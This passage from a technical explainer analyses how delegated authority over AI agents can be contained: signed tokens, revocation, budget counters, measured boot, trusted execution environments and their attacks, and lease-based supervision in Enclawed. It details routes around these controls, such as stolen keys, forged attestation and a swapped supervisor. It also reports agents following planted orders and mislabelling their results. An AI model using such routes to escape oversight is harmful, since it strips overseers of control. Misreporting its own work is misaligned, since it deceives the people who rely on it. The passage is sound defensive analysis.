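*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which describes an operating system for agents, makes the stronger claim that the limit keeping a child's capabilities within its parent's is "enforced by signature verification, not policy evaluation". In this design, every agent has a signed identity card that states the most it may ever do. A component called the Agent Kernel keeps the private keys away from the agents. When an agent asks to create a child, the Agent Kernel checks that the requested capabilities are within those on the parent's card before it issues the child's card.

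That is the ordinary spawn check. If the Agent Kernel's comparison has a bug, or somebody has altered it, the child can receive a card with too much authority and a valid signature. A service that sees only the child's card can't detect the excess. It would also need the parent's card to repeat the comparison, as the registry does in Niyikiza's design.

The signature does protect the card after the Agent Kernel has issued it. Suppose an operator later edits a policy file and mistakenly lets the version checker publish packages. AgentKernel allows only what both the policy and the signed card permit, so the version checker still can't publish. Zou and colleagues designed the cards partly to guard against careless operators, and their argument works well for that case, but it doesn't extend to an attacker who controls the host. Zou and colleagues count the Agent Kernel as part of the trusted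 computing base, exclude attacks that take over the host's operating-system kernel, and leave formal proofs for later work.

### Using a stolen parent token

Suppose that at noon an attacker takes over the host that runs both the coding agent and the version checker. The attacker can't widen the version checker's token, but the coding agent's token and private key are on the same host. The attacker can use them to sign requests as the coding agent and publish packages until 13:00. The registry accepts these requests because each carries a genuine token and proof of possession.

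The ceiling between the two agents is gone, but the one on the coding agent's own token remains, so the attacker still can't delete packages or touch any except `payments` and `basket`. Macaroons would do no better here, because T₀ is on the host too.

Tokens can preserve the ceiling between parent and child if the two run on separate hosts with separate keys. The version checker has to send the whole chain with each request, so an attacker who takes over its host finds the coding agent's token there, but not the coding agent's key.

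On the mailing list of the IETF group that works on web authorization, Neil Madden asked what would stop a child from reusing its parent's token. A macaroon's holder passes on T₁ and withholds T₀, but in Niyikiza's design the parent's token stays valid and travels with the child's. Niyikiza, replying as Niki (2026), explained that parent tokens stay valid on purpose, because a parent often makes several narrower tokens and needs to keep working itself. Proof of possession stops the child from using the parent's token. Niki accepted that the design lacks the macaroon's property of withholding the parent token, and that a stolen key exposes its token's authority until the token expires or somebody revokes it.

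Before the developer rebuilds the host, an attacker with the coding agent's key can also sign new tokens for keys kept on another computer, and keep using them from there after the rebuild. The root issuer has no record of tokens that agents make offline, so nobody can list them. They all stop working by 13:00, because no token can outlast its parent, but an attacker may need only a few seconds to publish a malicious package.

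A compromised host is a greater risk if it also stores the credentials for requesting root tokens. The attacker can then request a new token whenever the old one expires, limited only by what the root issuer will grant that host. Keeping the private key in hardware that does not export it would prevent the attacker from copying the key, but might not prevent the attacker from using the hardware to sign requests.

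### Revocation needs fresh information

At 12:10 the developer notices something odd and wants to cancel the version checker's token, which expires at 12:30. The registry checks tokens without contacting anyone, so the cancellation doesn't reach it, and it keeps accepting the token for another 20 minutes.

Niyikiza leaves revocation out of the draft and regards the delay as inherent in offline checking. The proposed remedy is to make tokens expire quickly. The March version called a short lifetime "operationally equivalent to revocation for most threat models", but the June version drops the phrase. It overstated the protection, because with a five-minute lifetime, an attacker who strikes just after the coding agent receives a token still has almost five minutes. The coding agent also has to contact the root issuer twelve times an hour to keep working.

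The developer could instead send cancellations directly to the registry, which could keep a list of cancelled tokens. Each request includes the whole chain, so if the developer cancels the coding agent's token, the registry can refuse every token descended from it, including those an attacker made in secret. A compromised host can't block the cancellation as long as the developer sends it from somewhere else.

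But the registry now depends on a recent copy of the list. If it loses contact with the list's source, it has to either reject legitimate agents or risk accepting cancelled tokens. AgentKernel has the same problem. In its design, revoking a parent's card invalidates the cards of all its descendants at once, but the revocation still has to reach services on other machines.

### A signed limit without a counter

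A token can limit each payment without limiting the total. Suppose the coding agent has a token that lets it rent cloud servers for up to £100 per request. The cloud provider checks every request against this limit, so 50 requests for £100 all pass, for a total of £5,000. Niyikiza acknowledges that the tokens don't limit how many allowed requests an agent makes.

Writing "£100 in total" into the token wouldn't enforce the limit by itself, because the signed text doesn't change as the agent spends. Delegation makes this worse. If the coding agent gives three children tokens for £40 each, together they can spend £120. The runtime can deduct each child's £40 from the parent's balance, but an attacker who controls the host can reset that balance.

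The provider therefore has to keep the count. It can attach one balance to the coding agent's token, since that token appears in every descendant's chain. With a limit L and an amount s already spent, it accepts a request for a only if

s + a ≤ L,

and adds a to s in the same transaction. If the three children each try to spend their £40, the provider accepts two requests and refuses the last, because £80 + £40 is more than £100. The compromised host can send as many requests as it likes without changing s.

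Two providers that accept the same token have to share the balance. If each keeps its own, the agents can spend £100 at each. The root issuer can avoid this by signing separate tokens, say £60 for one provider and £40 for the other, at the risk of allocating money to a provider the agents turn out not to need.

A provider could avoid keeping balances by returning a signed receipt after each payment that states how much is left. The agent would present the latest receipt with its next request. But a host that has spent £90 can present an old receipt showing £100 again, and its signature will still be valid. To reject it, the provider has to remember which receipt is current, so it still needs shared records.

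Proof of possession doesn't solve this either, though it needs similar records to stop someone from intercepting a signed payment request and sending it again. The draft recommends accepting each signed statement for about 30 seconds either side of its time stamp, which gives the interceptor up to a minute or so to resend it. That is tolerable for reading a package, but for payments and other actions that can't be undone, Niyikiza requires the service to remember each statement's unique number and refuse any repeat. If several servers accept the same requests, they have to share those numbers or require each statement to name the server it is for. An attacker who has the agent's key can still sign new requests with new numbers, and only the balance limits how much the attacker can spend that way.

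### Which resources gain protection, and from whom?

A signed token protects a resource only if the machine that controls the resource also checks the token. The summarising child could carry a signed token for reading `docs`, but the files are on the developer's laptop and the runtime there would check the token, so it wouldn't stop anyone who controls the laptop.

| Resource | Who checks the token | What an attacker on the agents' host can do |
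|---|---|---|
| Packages in the registry | The registry | Whatever the tokens with keys on that host allow, until they expire |
| Money at the cloud provider | The provider | Spend the remaining balance |
| Files in `docs` | The runtime on that host | Read or change all of them |
| Packages the agents have already downloaded | Nobody | Read or change the copies |

Moving `docs` to a file server on another machine would put it in the same position as the registry, except for documents an agent had already opened.

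The registry's own trusted computing base now matters more than the runtime's. Its permission code, operating system and administrators must be trustworthy, and its clock must be right, because a registry with a slow clock accepts expired tokens. It also has to interpret each request correctly, because Niyikiza's format authorizes a tool and its arguments but leaves the tool to work out which package the name `payments` refers to.

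The registry must also check the signatures. The draft builds on a widely used format in which each token names the method for checking its own signature, and one of the possible values is "none". A service that accepts "none" will accept any token an attacker writes. The draft requires services to reject "none" and to keep their own list of acceptable methods. Even a service that does all this correctly can be taken over, as agents took over OpenAI's package service in July 2026.

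Still, relying on the registry to check tokens adds little risk for its own packages, since the registry's operator could already alter them. Trusting the root issuer adds more risk. If many services accept its tokens, anyone who steals its signing key can create a valid grant for all of them, and the services cannot detect the forgery from the token. The shop should keep that key well away from any machine that runs its agents.

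## Can hardware or a second machine show that the check is still running?

When the web shop's runtime requests a new root token, the issuer can't distinguish the runtime the developer installed from an altered copy. The host's own report doesn't help, because whoever controls the host can falsify it. A security chip that records what the host loaded can provide better evidence, as can a processor that keeps the host's operating system out of the runtime's memory. A second machine can also take over deciding whether the agents may keep running.

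### Measured boot

Many computers have a security chip, usually a Trusted Platform Module, that can keep a record of the software loaded since the last restart. Before each component starts the next one, it computes that component's fingerprint, called a measurement, and sends it to the chip. The chip keeps a running value in a register. Software can't write to this register directly and can only ask the chip to fold in another measurement:

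new value = H(old value, measurement),

where H is a hash like the one in macaroons, but without a secret key. The register returns to its starting value only when the computer restarts.

Suppose an attacker changes the runtime's file on disk so that its check approves everything, and the host then restarts. The values below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Last component measured | Register on an unaltered host | Register on this host |
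|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0000 | 0000 |
| Boot loader | 4c1e | 4c1e |
| Kernel | 91b7 | 91b7 |
| Runtime | d20f | 7a35 |

The shop keeps the credential for requesting root tokens on a key server, a small machine elsewhere that releases the credential only to a host with the right software. The exchange takes four steps.

1. The runtime asks for the credential, and the key server replies with a random number it has never used before.
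2. The host passes the number to the chip, which signs it together with the register's value, 7a35.
3. The host sends the signed statement to the key server.
4. The key server confirms that this host's chip made the signature and that the statement includes the new number. It compares 7a35 with the value it expects, d20f, and refuses to release the credential.

The attacker can't change the register from 7a35 back to d20f, because that would take a measurement that hashes to d20f, and nobody can feasibly find one when fingerprints are of realistic length. A signed statement from before the change contains d20f but has an old number, so the key server rejects it. The attacker could alter the kernel to report a false measurement for the runtime, but the boot loader would already have measured the altered kernel. Nothing measures the first code to run, so the key server has to trust that code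 as well as the chip.

The attacker could also forward the random number to a second, unaltered host and return that host's signature. The key server therefore needs a record of which chip belongs to which host. It should also encrypt the credential so that only the software it has just checked can decrypt it.

### What a correct measurement misses

Suppose the runtime starts unaltered at nine o'clock, and at noon an attacker exploits a kernel bug to change the check in the runtime's memory. The register still contains d20f, because nothing has measured the runtime again. At 12:05 the key server sends a new random number, the chip signs it together with d20f, and the key server releases the credential to the altered runtime. The key server can tell from the random number that the signature is new, but the signed measurement was taken at nine o'clock, before the attack.

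Restarting the host every night limits how long such an attack can last. A restart wipes changes that exist only in memory, and if the attacker has also changed the kernel or runtime on disk, the register will hold a different value afterward. The attack can still continue until the next restart, and the attacker can keep any credential the key server has already released, so those credentials should expire quickly.

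The measurement also leaves out the grants, because the runtime updates them with every spawn and no fixed fingerprint could match them. An attacker can add the settings file to the summarising child's grant without changing any code. If the runtime has a bug in its comparison of grants, its fingerprint still matches the one the key server is set to accept, because the developer installed the buggy version.

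Measured boot doesn't stop the altered runtime from starting, so a wrong measurement matters only if another machine acts on it. The key server can deny the altered runtime new registry tokens. It can block access to `docs`, which is on the host's own disk, only if the disk is encrypted and the key server holds the key.

The developer also has to give the key server a new expected value after each update to the kernel or runtime, because the update changes the register and the server would otherwise lock out a legitimate runtime. Anyone who can edit that value can approve a malicious runtime, so the key server and its administrators are part of the trusted computing base.

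### Taking the host's operating system out of the base

A trusted execution environment records what was loaded and also tries to stop the host from changing the software afterwards. The current designs for servers, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that AMD's design treats the hypervisor as an attacker.

The processor encrypts each protected machine's memory with its own key, which the hypervisor never has. If the hypervisor swaps pages of that memory or restores old ones, the hardware detects the change when the machine next uses them. A separate security processor on the same chip measures the machine's initial contents and signs a report. A key server can check this report much as it would check one from a security chip.

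Suppose the company hired to run the web shop's agents puts the runtime in such a machine. A host administrator can no longer open the runtime's memory and add customers' orders to a child's grant. The shop can also check that the machine started with the agreed software before giving it the key to the order database.

The trusted base now has different members:

- The host's operating system, the hypervisor, the cloud's management software and administrators with access to them all leave it.
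- AMD joins it, including its chip designs, firmware, handling of secret keys and service for distributing certificates. Asad and colleagues describe this as exchanging trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one.
- The company that houses the computer stays in it, because the design assumes that nobody tampers physically with a running machine. In most clouds this company also operates the hypervisor, so the shop has to trust it in one role while distrusting it in the other.
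- Everything inside the protected machine stays in it too, including the machine's own kernel and anyone who can log in to it.

The last item matters most for agents with a shell. As with an ordinary virtual machine, the agent's commands should run outside the machine that holds the check. If a command altered the check from inside, the processor would protect the altered version from the host just as it protected the original.

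A shop that runs its own language model may also want a confidential GPU, a graphics processor that offers similar protection for the model and its data. This would help keep the shop's documents secret, but the ceiling doesn't depend on it. The runtime treats the model's output as hostile, so altering that output gives the host no more power than an attacker would get by hijacking the agent.

### Old state and missing messages

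The host still controls when the protected machine runs, and can pause it, stop it or take a snapshot of it. Stopping the runtime doesn't break the ceiling, because no agent can use its tools while the runtime is stopped.

Even when hardware protects the runtime's memory, the host can bring back a revoked permission by restoring an old copy of the disk. Memory protection doesn't cover the disk, so the runtime has to encrypt its grants before storing them. The host can't read or edit the encrypted file, but it can keep a copy. Suppose the host copies the disk on Monday, when the version checker may still publish packages, and the developer revokes that permission on Tuesday. If the host then restores Monday's disk and restarts the machine, the runtime decrypts a valid file that still grants the permission. In the same way, the host can restore a budget that the agents have already spent.

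The runtime needs a record outside the host to detect this. The key server could keep a fingerprint of the latest grants, update it with every change, and refuse to release credentials to a runtime that has started from any other version. If a crash occurred after only the grants or only the fingerprint had been updated, the two would no longer match, and a person would have to decide which version was right.

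A processor flaw can also allow memory to be reverted to an earlier state. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, describes CacheWarp, a software-only attack on SEV-SNP that let a hostile host undo a protected machine's recent changes to its own memory.

The host also carries the machine's network traffic, so it can hold back the message that revokes a child's access. Encryption lets the runtime detect a forged message, but not one that never arrives. A runtime that keeps working until told to stop is vulnerable to this, so it would be safer for the runtime to need regular permission to continue.

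### Three physical attacks

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on these protections, all using a small device that sits between a server's processor and its memory.

WireTap's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that their attack mainly breaks confidentiality, while Battering RAM mainly breaks integrity. KU Leuven, one of the two universities behind Battering RAM, says the device costs less than €50. Both attacks worked on servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, extended the threat to the newer DDR5, using equipment built from second-hand parts for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

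| Attack | What it broke | Cost of equipment | Reply from processor makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Integrity: an attacker could corrupt or replay protected memory in AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's SGX, a design that protects part of a program | Under €50 | Both called it out of scope. Intel said an optional integrity mode on newer processors gives more protection. |
| WireTap | Confidentiality: the researchers extracted the keys that sign SGX's attestation reports | Up to $1,000 | Intel called it out of scope |
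| TEE.fail | Confidentiality: the researchers extracted attestation keys for SGX and TDX, and other signing keys from a machine under SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Both called it out of scope |

AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) accepts that Battering RAM could compromise both confidentiality and integrity, but announces no mitigations. AMD took the same position on TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel says its memory encryption was never meant to protect integrity or prevent replay when an attacker has physical access. Both companies had excluded such attacks from the start, but that doesn't help a customer who bought the protection to avoid having to trust the server's owner.

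For a key server, the worst of these results is the theft of attestation keys. An attacker with a stolen key can sign a report that the correct runtime is running in a protected machine when an altered runtime is running on an ordinary computer. The signature is genuine, so the key server releases the credential. Chuang and colleagues extracted their Intel key from a machine with up-to-date status, so requiring current updates wouldn't have stopped them. They also passed Nvidia's check for confidential GPUs by presenting a report from a different computer while the work ran unprotected.

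The main defence is to accept reports only from particular processors in known, guarded buildings. Chuang and colleagues say that some services have begun to do this. Intel similarly suggests that owners use the certificates from attestation to prove which machines are theirs. A key server that follows this advice can reject a forged report from an unlisted machine, but it has to trust whoever guards the listed ones. A lasting repair would need new hardware, since Intel has indicated that an update can't change the encryption on existing processors.

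How much the physical attacks matter depends on who the shop is worried about. A contractor with its own servers can attach a device to a motherboard, but a hijacked agent can't, however much of the host's software it controls. TEE.fail also requires administrator access, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), and the contractor already has that. If the contractor rents its servers from a large cloud provider, its administrators would need help from someone inside the provider's building.

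### Attacks that need only software

Fabricked, an attack described in a paper for the USENIX Security 2026 conference, needs no physical access. Tom's Hardware reports that a malicious cloud host can use it to read and change all the memory of a machine under SEV-SNP, and to forge the machine's attestation reports. The researchers say that the attack works every time and doesn't require running any code in the victim's machine.

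Fabricked is more worrying for a capability ceiling than a €50 device, because a hostile host is the attacker that SEV-SNP is supposed to stop. An agent that gained control of the host might be able to use Fabricked. Other flaws have also exposed SEV-SNP to attacks it is meant to stop. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes one that could let a malicious hypervisor corrupt data that a protected program relies on. AMD has released mitigations for it. Asad and colleagues report that researchers combined firmware flaws on the first generation of SEV-SNP processors to extract the secret from which the attestation keys derive.

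A processor maker can often repair a flaw in firmware, and AMD sometimes does so even when an attack is out of scope. In December 2025, it issued mitigations for a flaw that could let someone with physical access run code on its security processor, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. The key server then has to refuse processors without the repair.

After BadRAM, a 2024 attack that also tampered with memory, AMD's firmware began to check the memory at start-up and report the result during attestation. TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), an announcement of a May talk, says that about $50 of custom hardware defeats the defences introduced after BadRAM by interfering while the machine is running. Like measured boot, the start-up check missed what happened later.

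A protected machine can leak information to its host even when its protections haven't been broken. A 2026 framework called TDXRay lets a host trace which parts of memory are used by a machine running under Intel's TDX. AMD's document on the framework, also titled *TDXRay*, treats such side channels as known and out of scope for AMD's own processors, and advises developers to write code whose timing doesn't depend on secrets. A host that traces memory use this way can't change a grant, but if it learns a signing key, it can issue its own grants.

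### Supervision from other machines

Enclawed is a security runtime for AI agents. Metere (2026) presented its newest version in October, in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents*. This version governs agents that start jobs on high-performance computing systems, where many connected computers share one calculation. It starts from this rule about the machine the agent runs on: "Any control that lives only on this host is assumed lost."

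Metere has a gate that reads each command the agent wants to use to launch a job, compares it with a fixed policy, and refuses anything it can't fully interpret. An attacker who takes over the agent's host can remove the gate, so Metere also relies on two other parts of the system, which stay in control after a job has started.

A group of coordinators, which should run on different machines, keeps a shared record of the rules and of which processes may act. A small program called the supervisor starts each process of the job and can pause or kill it. A process can be an AI agent or part of a scientific calculation.

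A process may take irreversible actions only while it has a lease, which is permission that lasts for a few seconds. To renew it, the supervisor regularly sends the coordinators a signed message called a heartbeat. The signing key is in a small USB device attached to the computer, and the device reports whether anyone has tampered with it. If enough coordinators agree, they record a new lease. The supervisor calculates the end of the lease as

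expiry = time the heartbeat was sent + length of lease − safety margin.

Suppose the lease is ten seconds long, the margin is half a second and the supervisor sends a heartbeat at 12:00:00. The coordinators' approval arrives at 12:00:02, but the lease still ends at 12:00:09.5. Because the lease runs from when the supervisor sent the heartbeat, the process stops before any coordinator could consider the lease expired, and an attacker can't extend the lease by delaying the approval.

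The supervisor checks the lease every tenth of a second. If the lease has run out, the supervisor pauses the process until a new lease arrives. If the device reports tampering or the coordinators have expelled the process, the supervisor kills the process and everything that process has started. Killing the process alone isn't enough, since in an early version 15 processes of a calculation kept running after their supervisors had died.

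Leases handle the case where a revocation message never arrives. Any change to the policy or the membership cancels every lease, and each process must renew under the new rules. A host that blocks notice of the change also blocks the renewal, so an unaltered supervisor pauses the process within seconds.

The coordinators could use this to enforce a capability ceiling, although Enclawed doesn't compare children's grants with their parents'. If the coordinators recorded which agent spawned which, they could stop renewing the version checker's lease as soon as the developer cancelled the coding agent's lease. Every descendant of the coding agent would then stop within one lease period, however deep the tree was.

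No single coordinator can grant a lease. With n coordinators, a decision needs

q = n − ⌊(n − 1)/3⌋

of them, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Four coordinators need three votes, so the system can keep working if one fails. If two fail, it can't renew any lease and all the processes pause. Metere chose this deliberately, preferring a stopped job to an unsupervised one.

### What Enclawed's tests show

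Metere ran a calculation with 16 processes twelve times, once without an attack and eleven times with one. All twelve runs ended as intended.

| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| Two of four coordinators crashed | All 16 processes paused after 3.2 seconds and resumed once the coordinators were back |
| An outsider resent 623 old heartbeats | The coordinators renewed no leases |
| Two of four coordinators signed conflicting decisions | The other two expelled them and carried on |
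| Two of four coordinators refused to cooperate | All 16 processes paused |
| One process's security device disappeared | The supervisor killed the process in 54 milliseconds |

In the last row, Metere deleted a file that stood in for the device. A separate experiment detached a real device holding the keys for all 16 processes. The first process terminated 0.3 seconds later, and the others followed.

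Shorter leases stop a process sooner, but they also make it pause during a brief network fault and require more signatures. The calculation in the table used six-second leases. When Metere repeated the loss of two coordinators with 16 AI agents and ten-second leases, the agents kept going for almost eight seconds before they paused. The device in the tests could make only about 20 signatures a second, and when about 28 processes needed new leases at once, eight of them paused for about a second.

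The agents used Gemma 4, a small open model. Four of them received planted orders to start a job 64 times larger than the policy allowed and another that would archive the user's home folder. Over five runs, they tried 24 times to follow these orders. The gate refused all 24 attempts and allowed all 108 legitimate launches. These results are encouraging, but the planted orders were fixed text that didn't adapt to refusals.

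Supervision added about three seconds to the start of each job and didn't measurably slow the calculation. But Metere works for the company that sells the system, and every test ran on one computer, with all the coordinators on it. The tests show that the lease rules work when programs crash or misbehave, but not how the system performs over a real network or whether it survives an attacker who takes over one of several machines.

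### What Enclawed can't guarantee

The coordinators may run on other computers, but the supervisor runs on the same computer as the process it controls, under the same user account. Metere acknowledges that this account or the administrator can stop the supervisor, and the process then keeps running without a lease. The coordinators detect that the heartbeats have stopped and expel the process, but they cannot stop it themselves.

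An attacker may be able to avoid even that by leaving the security device untouched, replacing the supervisor with one that never pauses anything, and using the device to keep sending good heartbeats. The device reports only on its own condition, not on the software around it, and any program under the user's account can request a signature from it. The program that manages the device logs each request, and the device regularly signs the log's latest state, so an investigator might find the misuse later. Enclawed's hardware therefore keeps the key from leaving the computer but, unlike measured boot, doesn't identify the software using it.

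An attacker who takes over the agent's host and finds the user's password for the computing system could also avoid supervision from the start by submitting a job directly, bypassing the program that attaches the supervisors. Metere leaves such launches to other Enclawed controls, which are also compromised if they run on that host. The computing system's administrators could change it to refuse every job without a lease, but Metere wanted a design that needs no such changes.

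A lease is more useful when the machine that owns a resource checks for it. If the web shop's registry checked with the coordinators before accepting a package, an agent without a lease couldn't publish a package, even if its supervisor was gone. An outside supervisor could also control the network switch or the hypervisor and cut off the host without relying on software running on it.

Leases don't make the agents' work correct either. In one run of the experiment with Gemma 4, every launch that the gate allowed was within the policy, but only five of the 16 agents reported a result that matched their own calculation. In an earlier run, 12 agents used the wrong settings but labelled the results as if they had used the right ones. Metere found these errors by recalculating the answers from the agents' logs.

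### Choosing between them

| Method | Attacker it stops | New trust it requires | Remaining failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation by a security chip | Someone who alters the runtime on disk and then needs a credential from another machine | The chip, the first code to run, and whoever maintains the expected values | The attacker changes the runtime after it has started, or changes the grants |
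| Trusted execution environment | A host administrator or hypervisor without physical access or a working exploit | The processor maker, its firmware, and the company that houses the computer | The host restores old data, or an attacker exploits a flaw in the processor or in the software inside |
| Separate supervisor | A hijacked agent that hasn't taken over its host; a compromised host too, if the resource itself demands a lease | The coordinators, their administrators and their signing devices | A compromised host ignores the order to stop, or an agent does harm within its permissions |

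None of these methods is likely to be worth the trouble for a developer with one coding agent on a laptop, because the files that matter are on the laptop. The contractor that runs agents for the web shop has a better reason to combine them. It could put the runtime in a protected machine on a listed server and run the agents' commands elsewhere. A key server controlled by the shop would check the attestation report, compare the fingerprint of the grants and issue tokens that last five minutes.

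An attacker who broke into the protected machine could still use its current tokens, and could get new ones as long as the attestation looked right. If the shop noticed something wrong, it could stop issuing tokens without the contractor's cooperation, and the last ones would expire within five minutes. The key server would then be the machine most worth attacking, but it can be much simpler than the runtime's host because it runs no agents and answers only a few kinds of request.
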